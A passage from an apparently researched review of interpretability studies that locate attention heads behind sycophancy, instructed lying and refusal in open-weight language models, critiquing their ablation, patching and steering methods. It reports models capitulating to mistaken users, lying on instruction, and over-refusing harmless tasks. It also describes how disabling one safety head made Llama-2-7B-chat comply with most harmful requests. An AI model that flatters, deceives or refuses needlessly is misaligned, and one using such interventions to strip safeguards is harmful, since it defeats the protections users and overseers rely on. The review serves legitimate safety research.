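The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If so, Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers before steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama's drop from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84 is hard to attribute to chance. On the same assumption, just over half of Gemma's gain in accuracy came from the steered model correcting wrong first answers.

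The comparison also favours heads because Genadi and colleagues ran a grid search over both the number of heads and the strength of the shift. Steering several MLP layers together produced worse, repetitive text, such as "Einstein, but Einstein...".

These results also don't show that the heads normally cause sycophancy. Genadi and colleagues tested random directions but not random heads, and they didn't ablate any heads. As with inference-time intervention, an experimenter could add the same constant vectors directly to the residual stream, so head steering must have worked better because of the vectors and layers it used.

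The shifts carried over to other questions to varying degrees. In Gemma, the sycophancy rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC. In Llama, it fell from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU and from 53.4% to 46.7% on ARC. Instructing Llama to stay truthful worked about as well on MMLU (58.3%).

### Attention to doubt, and overlap with truth

To find out what the heads respond to, Genadi and colleagues compared the 32 heads in Gemma with the highest probe accuracy to the 32 with the lowest. They divided each conversation into the question, the first answer, the user's objection, the model's sycophantic phrase ("My apologies") and the second answer. While the model wrote the last two parts, the high-accuracy heads attended mainly to the later parts of the conversation, including the objection. The low-accuracy heads spread their attention more evenly.

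This may explain only why the probes work. The output of a head that attends to "My apologies" will probably indicate that the reply is sycophantic, whether or not the head helped cause the reply. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering works by reducing attention to the user's doubt. But their method changes a head's output after that head has computed its attention weights, so it could reduce attention only in later heads.

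The steered replies also show that the model can apologize without changing its answer. In one example, steered Gemma still told the user "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", then repeated its correct answer about the T-Rex.

About a third of the top 32 sycophancy heads were also among the top 32 truthfulness heads, which were identified using Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention method. The two directions were mildly opposed within heads (mean cosine −0.22). Plain cosine similarity does not reliably show whether two probes detect the same thing, as Ying and colleagues showed for truth, so the behavioural evidence is more useful. Steering Gemma along the truthful direction made both its first and second answers more accurate but left the sycophancy rate unchanged. Steering against sycophancy lowered that rate with little effect on accuracy. A model's tendency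 to give true answers therefore seems at least partly separate from its tendency to keep them under pressure.

### One model, three kinds of sycophancy

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) tested whether different kinds of sycophancy rely on different heads. They wrote three personas that agree with people for different reasons. The "Passive Affiliative" persona agrees out of warmth, the "Strategic Ingratiation" persona to win approval, and the "Defensive Conflict-Avoidant" persona to avoid confrontation.

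Gemma-2-9B played each persona, and a neutral one, in 948 situations. In one, a manager presents misleading quarterly results as accurate and asks for a sign-off. Given only the replies and five personas to choose from (the fifth was openly anti-sycophantic), an AI judge picked the right one 57.8% of the time. From layer 14 onward, linear probes on the residual stream distinguished the three sycophantic personas perfectly.

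Perfect separation isn't surprising when each persona has its own system prompt. Jain and colleagues therefore wrote 80 situations without any persona, and new probes still separated the kinds with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each kind had its own type of situation, such as a hostile opponent for conflict avoidance, and a probe could detect the type of situation too. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the text.

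They then zero-ablated all 96 heads in six of the model's 42 layers, one at a time. For each head they measured the KL divergence, which is how much the ablation changed the next-token probabilities. They called a head selective if this effect was more than 1.5 times as large for one persona as the average for the other two. By this criterion, 26 heads were selective for the warm persona, and none for either of the others. (One figure caption describes head 12 in layer 18 as the only selective head, which contradicts the count of 26.)

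The result may be lopsided because the next token is easier to disturb under the warm persona than under the others, which would make many heads look selective for warmth. The separate effects of the ten heads in one group add up to 0.072 for the warm persona, 0.035 for the ingratiating one and 0.048 for the conflict-avoidant one. Adding random noise of equal size under each persona would test this explanation.

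Three individual heads illustrate how different measurements can disagree:

| Head | What stood out | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 10 | Attention to the persona description rose by 22 to 23 percentage points under all three personas | Small, and similar for all three |
| Layer 26, head 12 | The largest shift in attention of any head | Almost none |
| Layer 30, head 7 | Nothing, on six measures of attention and output size | Highest "specificity" of any head, 13 to 23 |

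Jain and colleagues describe the first head as a general gate for sycophancy. It may instead be a gate for personas, since a head that reads a persona description could respond the same way to a persona unrelated to sycophancy. The second head confirms that an attention map is poor evidence of a causal role.

The third head was visible only under ablation. Its specificity score seems to mean the opposite of what the paper claims. The score divides the effect of zero ablation by the effect of mean ablation, so a high value suggests that the head writes nearly the same vector on every prompt and carries little information about the situation. The evidence that ablating this head affects the warm persona 2.3 times as much as the other personas doesn't depend on the score.

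All of these effects are changes in the next-token distribution, not in how often the model is sycophantic.

### What joint ablation showed

Jain and colleagues also ablated heads together and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. These are the results for the warm persona:

| Heads ablated | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Ratio | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
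| Layer 22, heads 9 and 3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 | synergistic |
| Layer 26, head 6 and layer 22, head 9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 1.51 | synergistic |
| Layer 26, head 6 and layer 22, head 3 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 1.43 | synergistic |
| Layer 22, heads 10 and 11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 | redundant |
| Layer 22, head 9 and layer 18, head 5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.28 | redundant |
| Layer 22, head 3 and layer 18, head 5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 | redundant |
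| Top six heads | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.18 | subadditive |
| Top ten heads | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.96 | roughly additive |

The labels "synergistic" and "redundant" are doubtful. Removing a redundant pair together should have a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects, but the paper calls pairs "redundant" when the joint effect is smaller than that sum. Removing heads 10 and 11 of layer 22 together even did less damage than removing one of them alone, since their separate effects add up to 0.019 and at least one must therefore be 0.0095 or more. Two heads in the same layer also can't compensate for each other's removal.

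A simpler explanation fits all six pairs. For small changes, KL divergence grows with roughly the square of the change in the logits. Suppose that removing one head shifts the logits by a, removing the other shifts them by b, and the two shifts simply add. Then

ratio ≈ |a + b|² / (|a|² + |b|²)

which is 2 if the shifts are identical, 1 if they are unrelated and 0 if they cancel exactly. (The lengths here give more weight to probable tokens.) A ratio of 1.74 is therefore what we'd expect from two heads that push the output in much the same direction, and 0.24 from two that push in nearly opposite directions. Neither requires any interaction between the heads. Measuring the joint effect on a logit difference, where independent effects add up, would help to settle the question.

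The group results are evidence against a small sycophancy circuit, at least in these layers. Ablating the top ten heads together had only 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of ablating a full layer, depending on the persona. The joint effect was 0.070 for the warm persona, 0.052 for the ingratiating one and 0.061 for the conflict-avoidant one. That is a ratio of about 1.2, so the group would fail the paper's selectivity test.

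The ingratiating persona is the clearest example of a trait that is compact in the residual stream but not concentrated in heads. Adding eight directions to the stream in a neutral run recovered 98% of the persona's effect on average, yet no head was selective for it.

### Facts and opinions in Gemma and Llama

Two forms of sycophancy may share a representation in some models but not in others. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared endorsing a false belief with agreeing with an opinion. They generated conversations in which the user objects to the model's first reply, and collected 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic responses of each type from each model. They then used residual-stream activations to train probes and build steering vectors on one type, and tested them on the other.

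| Test | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual probe on factual / opinion examples (AUROC) | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
| Opinion probe on opinion / factual examples (AUROC) | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |
| Change in factual sycophancy, factual / opinion vector | 68 / 64 points | 22 / 11 points |
| Change in opinion sycophancy, opinion / factual vector | 80 / 82 points | 59 / 19 points |
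| Cosine between the two steering vectors | +0.84 | −0.11 |

In Gemma, a vector from either type worked about equally well on both. In Llama, transfer was much weaker, and two separate vectors reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined vector.

Gemma's shared representation might partly reflect the wording of its apologies. A classifier given only the text of the responses reached an AUROC of 0.97 on Gemma's factual examples, close to the probe's 0.98. Gemma tends to capitulate with stock phrases such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", and a vector that produces such phrases would work for both facts and opinions. In Llama, the probes outperformed the text classifier by 0.03 to 0.08.

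Baez and colleagues didn't examine heads, but their results affect how far a list of sycophancy heads can generalize. Heads found with factual questions in Llama may explain little of its tendency to agree with opinions. The study tested only one model from each family, so it is too early to attribute the difference between the models to their families.

### Style modulation heads

Some heads seem to control persona in general. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) studied six traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and being a "loser" who expects to fail. For each trait, the researchers used system prompts to tell the model either to show the trait or not to show it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases.

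They selected heads in two steps. First, they compared persona vectors across layers and looked for a sudden change of direction. In Qwen, this happened after the attention part of layer 20, and steering the attention output there amplified most traits much more than steering other layers' outputs did. Then they scored each head in that layer by

s_h = v_h · Σ_j v_j

where v_h is the difference in head h's write vector between the two kinds of prompt, and the sum runs over all heads in the layer. Heads 3, 5 and 28 came out on top for all six traits, and Izawa and colleagues named them style modulation heads. Llama had three such heads in layer 14. The score favours heads with large outputs, since they also determine most of the sum, but a version based on cosine similarity gave a consistent ranking.

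To test whether high-scoring heads are necessary for a trait, the researchers told Qwen to display the trait and zero-ablated these heads one after another, starting in layer 20 and continuing in layers 15 and 19. Trait scores fell sharply, and then ablating high-scoring heads in layers 24 and 18 had little further effect. Ablating random heads caused no sharp drop.

Scores on MMLU, which tests knowledge, and a judge's ratings of coherence both remained stable. The coherence ratings are the stronger evidence, because in the same paper MMLU scores barely changed even when steering had reduced the text to nonsense. Instruction following, measured with IFEval, held up as heads in layers 20 and 15 were removed, but the paper doesn't claim this for layer 19.

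These heads matter for displaying a persona, and removing the first of them leaves most other abilities intact. But they aren't specific to sycophancy, since the same three heads are also involved in humour and evil. Because the traits came from system prompts, the heads may carry the instruction to play a role. A model that flatters users without being told to might do so through other heads. Running the same ablation on Qwen's unprompted sycophancy would test this.

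Steering usually worked best when applied to the small group of heads. Izawa and colleagues compared five intervention sites by how far each could change a trait while the text remained coherent. The style modulation heads worked best in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were amplifying evil, sycophancy and hallucination, where steering the residual stream just after attention worked better.

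Izawa and colleagues also tested two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and found such heads in several attention layers rather than concentrated in one, as in the smaller models. They suggest that larger models spread a function more widely, although both models also differ in architecture from the smaller ones.

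## Do lying and sycophancy use the same heads?

A model that lies when instructed and a model that gives in to a mistaken user may both internally represent their answers as false. Researchers first looked for the heads behind instructed lying and later compared them with heads involved in sycophancy.

### Making a lying model answer honestly

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told LLaMA-2-70B-chat either to be honest or to lie, then asked whether simple statements were true or false. To rule out ignorance as the cause of wrong answers, they kept only statements that a much smaller Llama model judged correctly with a probability above 85%. They also wrote the opening words of the reply, because the model was otherwise biased towards "False" when told to lie. With the best lying prompts, accuracy was often below 5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must have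 been using whether the statement was true to choose the wrong answer.

They then copied head outputs from the honest run into the lying run, at the last 25 token positions. Patching all 320 attention heads in layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. To find out which of these heads mattered, they left one head at a time out of the patch and tested the rest on 50 statements about science. Leaving out any one of 46 heads lowered accuracy, while leaving out most of the others made no difference. Patching only the 46 worked better than patching all 320 (83% accuracy versus 64% on the full set of science statements), perhaps because patching some of the other heads lowers accuracy.

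The 46 heads came from one pair of prompts and one topic. The table shows how well they carried over.

| Instruction to lie | Topic | Accuracy, honest | Accuracy, lying | Accuracy, lying with 46 heads patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the wrong answer (used for selection) | Science | 96% | 4% | 83% |
| Always give the wrong answer | Inventions | 81% | 20% | 40% |
| Answer "in a lying manner" | Science | 99% | 3% | 98% |
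| Answer "in a lying manner" | Inventions | 94% | 8% | 89% |
| Answer "in an inaccurate manner" | Science | 96% | 3% | 44% |
| Answer "in an inaccurate manner" | Inventions | 81% | 12% | 35% |

Patching helped in all six of these cases, but in three of them the model still gave more wrong answers than right ones. Copying outputs from the lying run into the honest run cut accuracy on science from 96% to 20% with the selection prompts, but only to 71% with an instruction to answer "in a deceptive manner".

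Patching these heads is often enough to restore honesty, but the search doesn't show whether they are the only ones that matter. With 50 statements, a single changed answer could get a head selected. The search would also miss two heads that duplicate each other, since the patch still works when either one is left out. Campbell and colleagues report no comparison with 46 random heads from the same layers.

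It is also unclear what information the heads carry. Campbell and colleagues suggest it could be a "truth" bit, an "intent" bit or something less interpretable. An experimenter could distinguish the first two by patching the heads' activations from an honest run about a true statement into a lying run about a false one. The model should then answer "False" if the heads carry the intention to be honest, and "True" if they carry the verdict on the true statement.

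### Removing heads until the model stops lying

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan and colleagues removed heads instead of patching them. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie when answering questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" They used only questions that the model nearly always answered correctly when asked plainly and nearly always answered wrongly when told to lie. Zeroing 12 of the 1,024 heads, chosen by the greedy search described earlier, reduced the rate of wrong answers to its level without the instruction to lie.

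One strength of the measure is that it counts everything except the correct word as a lie, so an ablation that produced gibberish would have raised the score. Since the score fell, the model must have gone back to giving the right answer.

But ablating the 12 heads may have reduced lying because the model no longer followed the instruction to lie. Huan and colleagues found that the chat-template tokens just before the reply attend to words like "lie" around layers 11 and 12, and that the last token reads from these tokens around layer 13. The heads with the largest individual effects were in layers 13 and 15. *Representations in Motion* (2026), which patched single heads in a lying task, also found the strongest ones in layers 13 to 15. A head that passes on "tell a lie" might also pass on "answer in French". Ablating the same 12 heads under harmless instructions would test this.

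Greedy selection finds a set of heads that works, but it may not be the smallest or only such set, and its effect is probably inflated on the questions used to choose it. The evidence for longer answers is mostly one example, in which the model was told to lie about Jeff Bezos and described a line cook from New Orleans when intact, but the founder of Amazon when 20 heads were zeroed. Huan and colleagues do not describe a comparison with random groups of heads, although most single heads in the layers they checked had little effect.

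*The Point of No Return* (2026) uses stricter controls. It patches heads across the sentence in which a model's written reasoning commits to deception, and compares the effect with that of patching random heads, patching random heads from the same layers, and patching in outputs from deceptive sentences in unrelated examples. The last control tests whether the effect requires honest information or would occur with any replacement.

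### Comparing the two rankings

Neither of the early studies looked at sycophancy. Pandey compared it with lying in twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. He ranked heads by how much their write vectors differed between two sets of prompts, and used different trivia questions for sycophancy and for factual lying.

| Name of the task | What the prompts contain | What the contrast compares |
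|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | a user states an answer and asks "Am I correct?" | wrong users and right users |
| Factual lying | a question whether a statement is true or false | false statements and true ones |
| Instructed lying | an instruction to be dishonest or honest | instructions to lie and to tell the truth |
| Opinion | contested claims, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza | agreement and disagreement |

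The names of the two contrasts are misleading, because both come down to whether a stated answer is correct. In "factual lying" the model only judges a statement and doesn't lie. Pandey says he uses "lying" for an internal signal that separates true from false assertions. The sycophancy contrast doesn't compare giving in with resisting. If a model checks claims with the same heads however they are phrased, we should expect the heads for the two contrasts to overlap a good deal.

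Pandey took the top √N heads for each task, where N is the number of heads in the model. A model with 1,024 heads therefore has 32 on each list, and about one head would appear on both by chance. The overlap between sycophancy and factual lying ranged from 40% of the list in Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B, with a median of 67%. In the eight models where Pandey shuffled heads within each layer, fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 gave as much overlap.

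Instructed lying is the only one of these tasks that requires the model to say something false. In the seven models tested, its heads usually overlapped much less with the sycophancy heads.

| Model | Sycophancy heads shared with factual lying | Sycophancy heads shared with instructed lying |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 of 26 | 7 of 26 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
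| Qwen3-8B | 25 of 34 | 25 of 34 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Phi-4 | 16 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 of 72 | 26 of 72 |

The median overlap falls from 72% to 36%. That is still far above chance, but even unrelated tasks can overlap more than chance predicts, because some heads have large outputs on almost any task. In Pandey's unrelated controls, on sentiment and topic, the overlap was 4 to 7 times chance. The overlap for instructed lying in Gemma-2-2B was 5.5 times chance, so it may reflect only this general reuse.

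Ranking heads by their causal effect also gives mixed results. When Pandey patched heads one at a time in three of the smaller models, the top 15 for sycophancy and factual lying shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. The overlap in Llama is about 14 times what chance would give, but much smaller than the 21 of 32 heads shared under the write-vector ranking for the same model. (Pandey reports 2.8 times chance, apparently from using Gemma's head count.) The Llama patching test also used the most data, 150 pairs of prompts instead of 30.

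The strongest evidence for shared machinery comes from path patching. Pandey used this method to measure the effect of each connection from one head to another, or from a head to the output. Across 275 connections in Gemma-2-2B, the effects on sycophancy and on factual lying had a correlation of 0.993. With instructed lying added, the correlations on 216 shared connections were still between 0.973 and 0.996, and Phi-4 gave similar values. This suggests instructed lying has more in common with sycophancy in these two models than their lists of top heads imply. A few very strong connections can dominate such a correlation, though, so a rank correlation would be a useful check.

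### Heads that resist the user

Zeroing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%. Zeroing randomly chosen heads with similarly large output matrices moved the logit difference by 0.61, compared with 3.91 for the shared heads, so the effect doesn't come just from removing heads with large weights.

If removing the heads makes the model more sycophantic, they normally reduce sycophancy. In Gemma, they seem to help the model resist a mistaken user, much as heads A and B in the invented model trigger a correction. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looks for heads that instead carry the user's stated opinion. Removing these should make the model less sycophantic. The study ranks them by how ablation changes sycophancy and accuracy rather than by patching, because a head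 that carries the opinion may also have other functions that patching doesn't reveal.

Pandey concludes that the shared heads control deference and not knowledge, although he selected them partly for their response to true and false statements. Removing them left the model just as good at telling true statements from false ones, so other components must be able to make that judgement in the true-or-false task. The model's behaviour depends on the shared heads only in the sycophancy task, even though they respond in both.

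The shared heads might also represent the upcoming reply more than the judgement behind it. When Pandey projected the shared direction onto Gemma's vocabulary, one end corresponded to words like "none" and "neither", and the other to "yup" and "agreed".

Qwen3-8B doesn't fit the account of resistance. It agreed with every mistaken user at first, and zeroing its shared heads lowered sycophancy by 61 points. Losing a signal that the user is wrong shouldn't make a model disagree more. Its true-or-false accuracy stayed at 50%, the same as guessing, so it isn't evidence that any knowledge survived. One possible explanation is that zeroing also removes the heads' constant output, which could bias one model towards "yes" and another towards "no". An experimenter could test this by measuring how often the ablated model agrees with users who are right. If that rate changes in the same direction as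 sycophancy, the ablation has mostly changed the model's readiness to say yes.

The same doubt applies to a test that switches off all of a model's heads and then restores one or two. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring two shared heads made the model agree with 58% of mistaken users, compared with 32% for the intact model. In Phi-4, restoring a single head raised agreement from 1% to 41%. Pandey takes this as evidence that the heads are sufficient for sycophancy. But Phi-4 is hardly ever sycophantic when intact, so the restored head isn't reproducing the model's normal behaviour. And a model with only one or two working heads receives so little of the conversation that its "yes" may have nothing to do with the user's belief.

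Even a reliable reduction in sycophancy may have side effects. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes an intervention that greatly reduces sycophancy and leaves most other abilities intact, but also makes the model less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

The results from Qwen3-8B support the claim in Pandey's title that models know the user is wrong and agree anyway. Its heads write different vectors when the user is wrong than when the user is right, although the model agrees in both cases. The evidence from Gemma-2-2B is weaker because the model resisted most of the mistaken users, and the average difference could come mainly from those cases. Splitting the prompts by the model's reply would show whether it does.

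### Shared heads, different directions

A head can matter for two tasks but write something different in each. Pandey compared the write-vector differences for sycophancy with those for factual lying in the top 20 heads of each of six models. The mean cosine was 0.81 in Gemma-2-2B and between 0.43 and 0.56 in the others. In five of the six models, at least one head had a negative cosine, and the lowest was −0.27 in Qwen3-8B. These heads write in mildly opposed directions on the two tasks, so shifting all the heads along the sycophancy direction would affect the two tasks differently.

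The opinion task differs much more. Four heads in Gemma-2-2B and 29 in Llama-3.3-70B rank high for opinions as well as for sycophancy and factual lying. But the opinion direction is almost perpendicular to the one for factual correctness, with a cosine below 0.14 in absolute value in every model tested. Zeroing the heads common to all three tasks made Gemma-2-2B slightly more likely to agree with opinions and Llama-3.3-70B slightly less likely. The overlap alone is therefore weak evidence of what the shared heads do in the opinion task.

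Pandey's results seem to conflict with those of Ying and colleagues, whose probes for factual truth mostly failed on sycophantic lying. Pandey's sycophancy probes worked fairly well on factual statements in three models, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. He credits his use of mean differences, which he says leave out task-specific variation, but his appendix describes logistic-regression probes on the residual stream. The difference in labels seems a better explanation. Ying and colleagues paired replies in which the model switched to the user's answer with replies in which it kept its own, so a probe had to detect that the model was abandoning its earlier answer. Pandey's probe only had to detect that the user was wrong, which is much closer to factual truth.

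### Why ablation fails at 70 billion parameters

In Mistral-7B, patching the shared heads and mean-ablating them both had clear effects. In two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, only patching did. The table gives the effects in percent, with positive values in the direction expected if the heads matter. (Llama-3.3 is Llama-3.1 with different post-training, which a later section covers.)

| Model | Shared heads, as a share of all heads | Patching, shared heads | Patching, random heads | Mean ablation, shared heads | Mean ablation, random heads |
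|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.3% | 19.4 | 1.0 | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.1% | 13.1 | 0.7 | −5.2 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0% | 13.2 | −3.4 | −20.1 | −3.4 |

Pandey attributes this to redundancy in the large models, where other pathways carry the same signal, so the shared heads are sufficient but not necessary. Alternatively, the shared heads may be one of several pathways that each carry part of the signal.

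Patching the shared heads restored only about 13% of the gap between the two kinds of prompts. If those heads were sufficient on their own, it should have restored nearly all of the gap. The result fits better with the shared heads being one route among several. But removing a head that supplies part of the signal should cause at least a small loss, and here mean ablation moved the result the other way. Later layers may have compensated for the loss, as in self-repair, or even overcorrected.

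The failed ablations are also weak evidence. In Llama-3.1-70B, ablation changed the sycophancy rate by 3.5 points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17, so a fairly large effect remains possible. Pandey argues that Llama-3.3-70B's sycophancy rate, at 3.5%, was too low to change much. But the rate could have risen, as it did under ablation in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate by 27 points.

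That last intervention removes the direction whichever component wrote it, so the result shows that the direction matters but not that the shared heads supply it. Pandey found signs of other routes in Qwen2.5-72B, where ablating some late MLPs changed the logit difference by up to 4.7 but barely changed what the shared heads wrote along the sycophancy direction.

The selection rule also makes it harder to compare model sizes. Because the lists grow only with the square root of the number of heads, the shared set is 6% of the heads in Gemma-2-2B but about 1% in the 70B models. Ablating larger groups in the 70B models, with random groups of the same size as controls, would show whether shared heads stop being necessary in larger models or whether more of them must be removed to see an effect.

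The value used to replace a head's output may also matter. In a separate control on Llama-3.3-70B, intervening on the shared heads shifted the logit difference by 4.60, compared with 0.17 for random heads with similar output matrices. Pandey calls this a patching experiment in the text, but in his table he defines the shift as the result of zeroing the heads. If the table is right, these heads are necessary under zero ablation but not under mean ablation.

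A direct test would patch every head except the shared ones. If that restored the whole gap, the shared heads would be redundant. If it restored roughly 87%, they would be one route among several.

The ICML 2026 website lists the paper, whose only author is Pandey, but no other group appears to have replicated it yet. The overlap appeared in twelve models from five companies, so a fluke in any one model would matter little, but all twelve results depend on the same prompts and ranking method. A replication would be most informative if it ranked heads by patching and compared prompts that produced sycophantic answers with prompts that didn't.

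## Is refusal held in a few heads?

The evidence on refusal is mixed. Altering a single attention head made one model comply with most harmful requests. In another model, replacing the outputs of heads one at a time had almost no effect. The two experiments differ in so many ways that their results may not contradict each other.

### One head in Llama 2

The strongest evidence for concentration comes from *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, which scores heads with Ships. In its original form, Ships measures how far disabling a head shifts the next-token probabilities (in KL divergence). The rationale is that a safety-trained model responds to nearly all harmful requests with similar refusals, so any shift is probably towards compliance. However, the score also counts a change from one wording of a refusal to another.

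Disabling the highest-scoring head for each harmful request raised the share of requests that Llama-2-7B-chat complied with from 0.04 to 0.64, averaged over three sets of requests. In Vicuna-7B, the share rose from 0.27 to 0.55.

Choosing a different head for each request could overstate the importance of any single head. The researchers therefore also chose one fixed head for each set of requests, based on the angle by which disabling a head rotates the main directions of the last layer's activations. On two of the sets, disabling the fixed head raised compliance by 0.63 and 0.58, nearly as much as disabling heads chosen for each request (0.66 and 0.62).

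They also disabled all 1,024 heads one at a time. Disabling most of them had a negligible effect, and the few that mattered were the same on both sets. Scores on five ordinary benchmarks fell only slightly, so the effect was fairly specific. The most important head is in one of the first few layers, which suggests that it supplies information that later components turn into a refusal.

### Flattened attention and deleted output

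These results depend on disabling a head in an unusual way, by flattening its attention so that every position attends equally to all tokens up to that point. The paper also tests a method close to deletion, which scales the head's output down to almost zero. The table shows how much disabling one head changed the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-chat complied with.

| Intervention | Choice of head | Malicious Instruct | JailbreakBench |
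|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened attention | fixed for the set | +0.63 | +0.58 |
| Output scaled down | fixed for the set | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Flattened attention | separate for each request | +0.66 | +0.62 |
| Output scaled down | separate for each request | +0.07 | +0.03 |

The paper argues that flattening has its effect because safety heads extract harmful features from a request, and a head with uniform attention no longer can. But a deleted head can't pass on those features either, so this doesn't explain why flattening and deletion have different effects. A possible explanation is that a flattened head still writes to the residual stream, and what it writes is misleading. This is conjecture, but a small example shows how it could work.

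Suppose a request has 20 tokens, one of them harmful. A head would write 10 units along a direction that favours refusal if it attended only to the harmful token, and −4 if it attended only to an ordinary one. Normally it puts 90% of its attention on the harmful token and 10% on the others, so it writes 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 8.6 units. Other heads contribute 2 units, and the model refuses if the total is above 1.

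| State of the head | What it writes | Total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 8.6 | 10.6 | refusal |
| Deleted | 0 | 2 | refusal |
| Flattened | (10 − 19 × 4) / 20 = −3.3 | −1.3 | compliance |

The other heads are enough to produce a refusal when this head's output is removed, but not when it outputs what it would for a mostly ordinary request. This is Li and Janson's distinction between deletion and spoofing, discussed in the section on ablation. On this account, the head in Llama 2 can override the other sources of refusal, but the model can refuse without it.

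The comparison isn't entirely like for like, because the researchers apparently selected heads separately for each method, and the two top-ten lists had very few heads in common. It is therefore unclear what effect deleting the head with the largest flattening effect would have. The researchers also suggest that redundancy may cause a deletion test to miss some safety heads.

### Heads that work against refusal

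Some heads make refusal less likely. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* examined such heads in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The researchers trained a linear probe on the last layer to predict refusal and applied it at every token. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the thinking, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that mark its end. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

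The high score before the drop is hard to interpret. The probe learned refusal from responses to harmful requests and non-refusal from ordinary conversations, so a high score may only mean that the text concerns something harmful. The drop is more informative because it separates models that tend to comply with harmful requests from those that tend to refuse them.

To find out which heads cause the drop, the researchers applied the probe to each head's write vector separately, at the position where the drop occurs. A small fraction of heads, scattered over the deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. Zeroing 3% of these heads brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10%. Two of the study's models had rates of 31% and 32% on JailbreakBench when intact.

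The paper doesn't make clear whether the 3% refers to all heads or only to those that suppress refusal. In a model with 1,024 heads, the first reading means about 30 heads and the second only a handful. The main experiment also lacks a comparison with random heads.

If the result holds, whether these models refuse depends on the balance between heads that favour refusal and heads that oppose it. A search only for heads whose removal weakens refusal would miss the heads that oppose it.

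### Patching heads one at a time

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, provide the main evidence against concentration. They studied over-refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the model declines a harmless task, such as judging the sentiment of a violent sentence, because the text looks dangerous. They paired a prompt the model refused with one it answered, copied one head's output at the last token from the answered prompt into the refused one, and checked whether the refusal disappeared.

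Maskey and colleagues found that intervening on a single attention head rarely flipped a refusal. The three best heads each flipped 3 of 49 over-refusals, and none of the 15 heads tested on harmful requests flipped any of 10 refusals. Steering the residual stream at layer 30 instead reduced over-refusal from 55% to 17.55%. The researchers conclude that refusal depends on task-specific circuits distributed over many layers.

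The contrast between heads and layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because steering the residual stream works equally well whether the signal comes from a few heads or many.

The patching test could also miss duplicate heads, as any test of single heads could, and it would miss a head that acts at an earlier token. It used only ten harmful requests, so a head that flipped one refusal in five would leave all ten unchanged about 11% of the time.

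### One direction, many writers

The best-known result on localizing refusal is about a direction in the residual stream, not a set of heads. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues identified a single direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and controls whether a model refuses. When Maskey and colleagues replicated this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. The model refused none of the benign prompts before or after the removal.

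A signal along a single direction can come from many sources. Write vectors add up, so one head could supply the whole refusal signal, or every head could supply a little, and MLPs can contribute too. The heads don't even have to write exactly along the refusal direction, r. In a stream with two dimensions and r = (1, 0), one head might write (1, 2) and another (1, −2). Their sum, (2, 0), points along r, though neither vector does. Removing r from the stream eliminates the signal in all these cases, so the experiment doesn't show how many heads wrote it.

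Refusal may also involve more than one direction. In the same study, the over-refusal direction varied with the task, and its average had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction at layer 17. Removing the harmful-refusal direction cut refusal of harmful requests from 65% to 20%, but over-refusal only from 55% to 25%. Heads that write the signal for one kind of refusal may therefore contribute much less to the other.

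### From detecting harm to writing refusal

*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, September 2026) traces part of the route from a harmful word to a refusal. It uses 51 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as requests to explain how to make a bomb and how to make a model. It defines a detection head as one in which the prompt's last token attends more to the differing word when that word is harmful. These heads are mostly in the early and middle layers.

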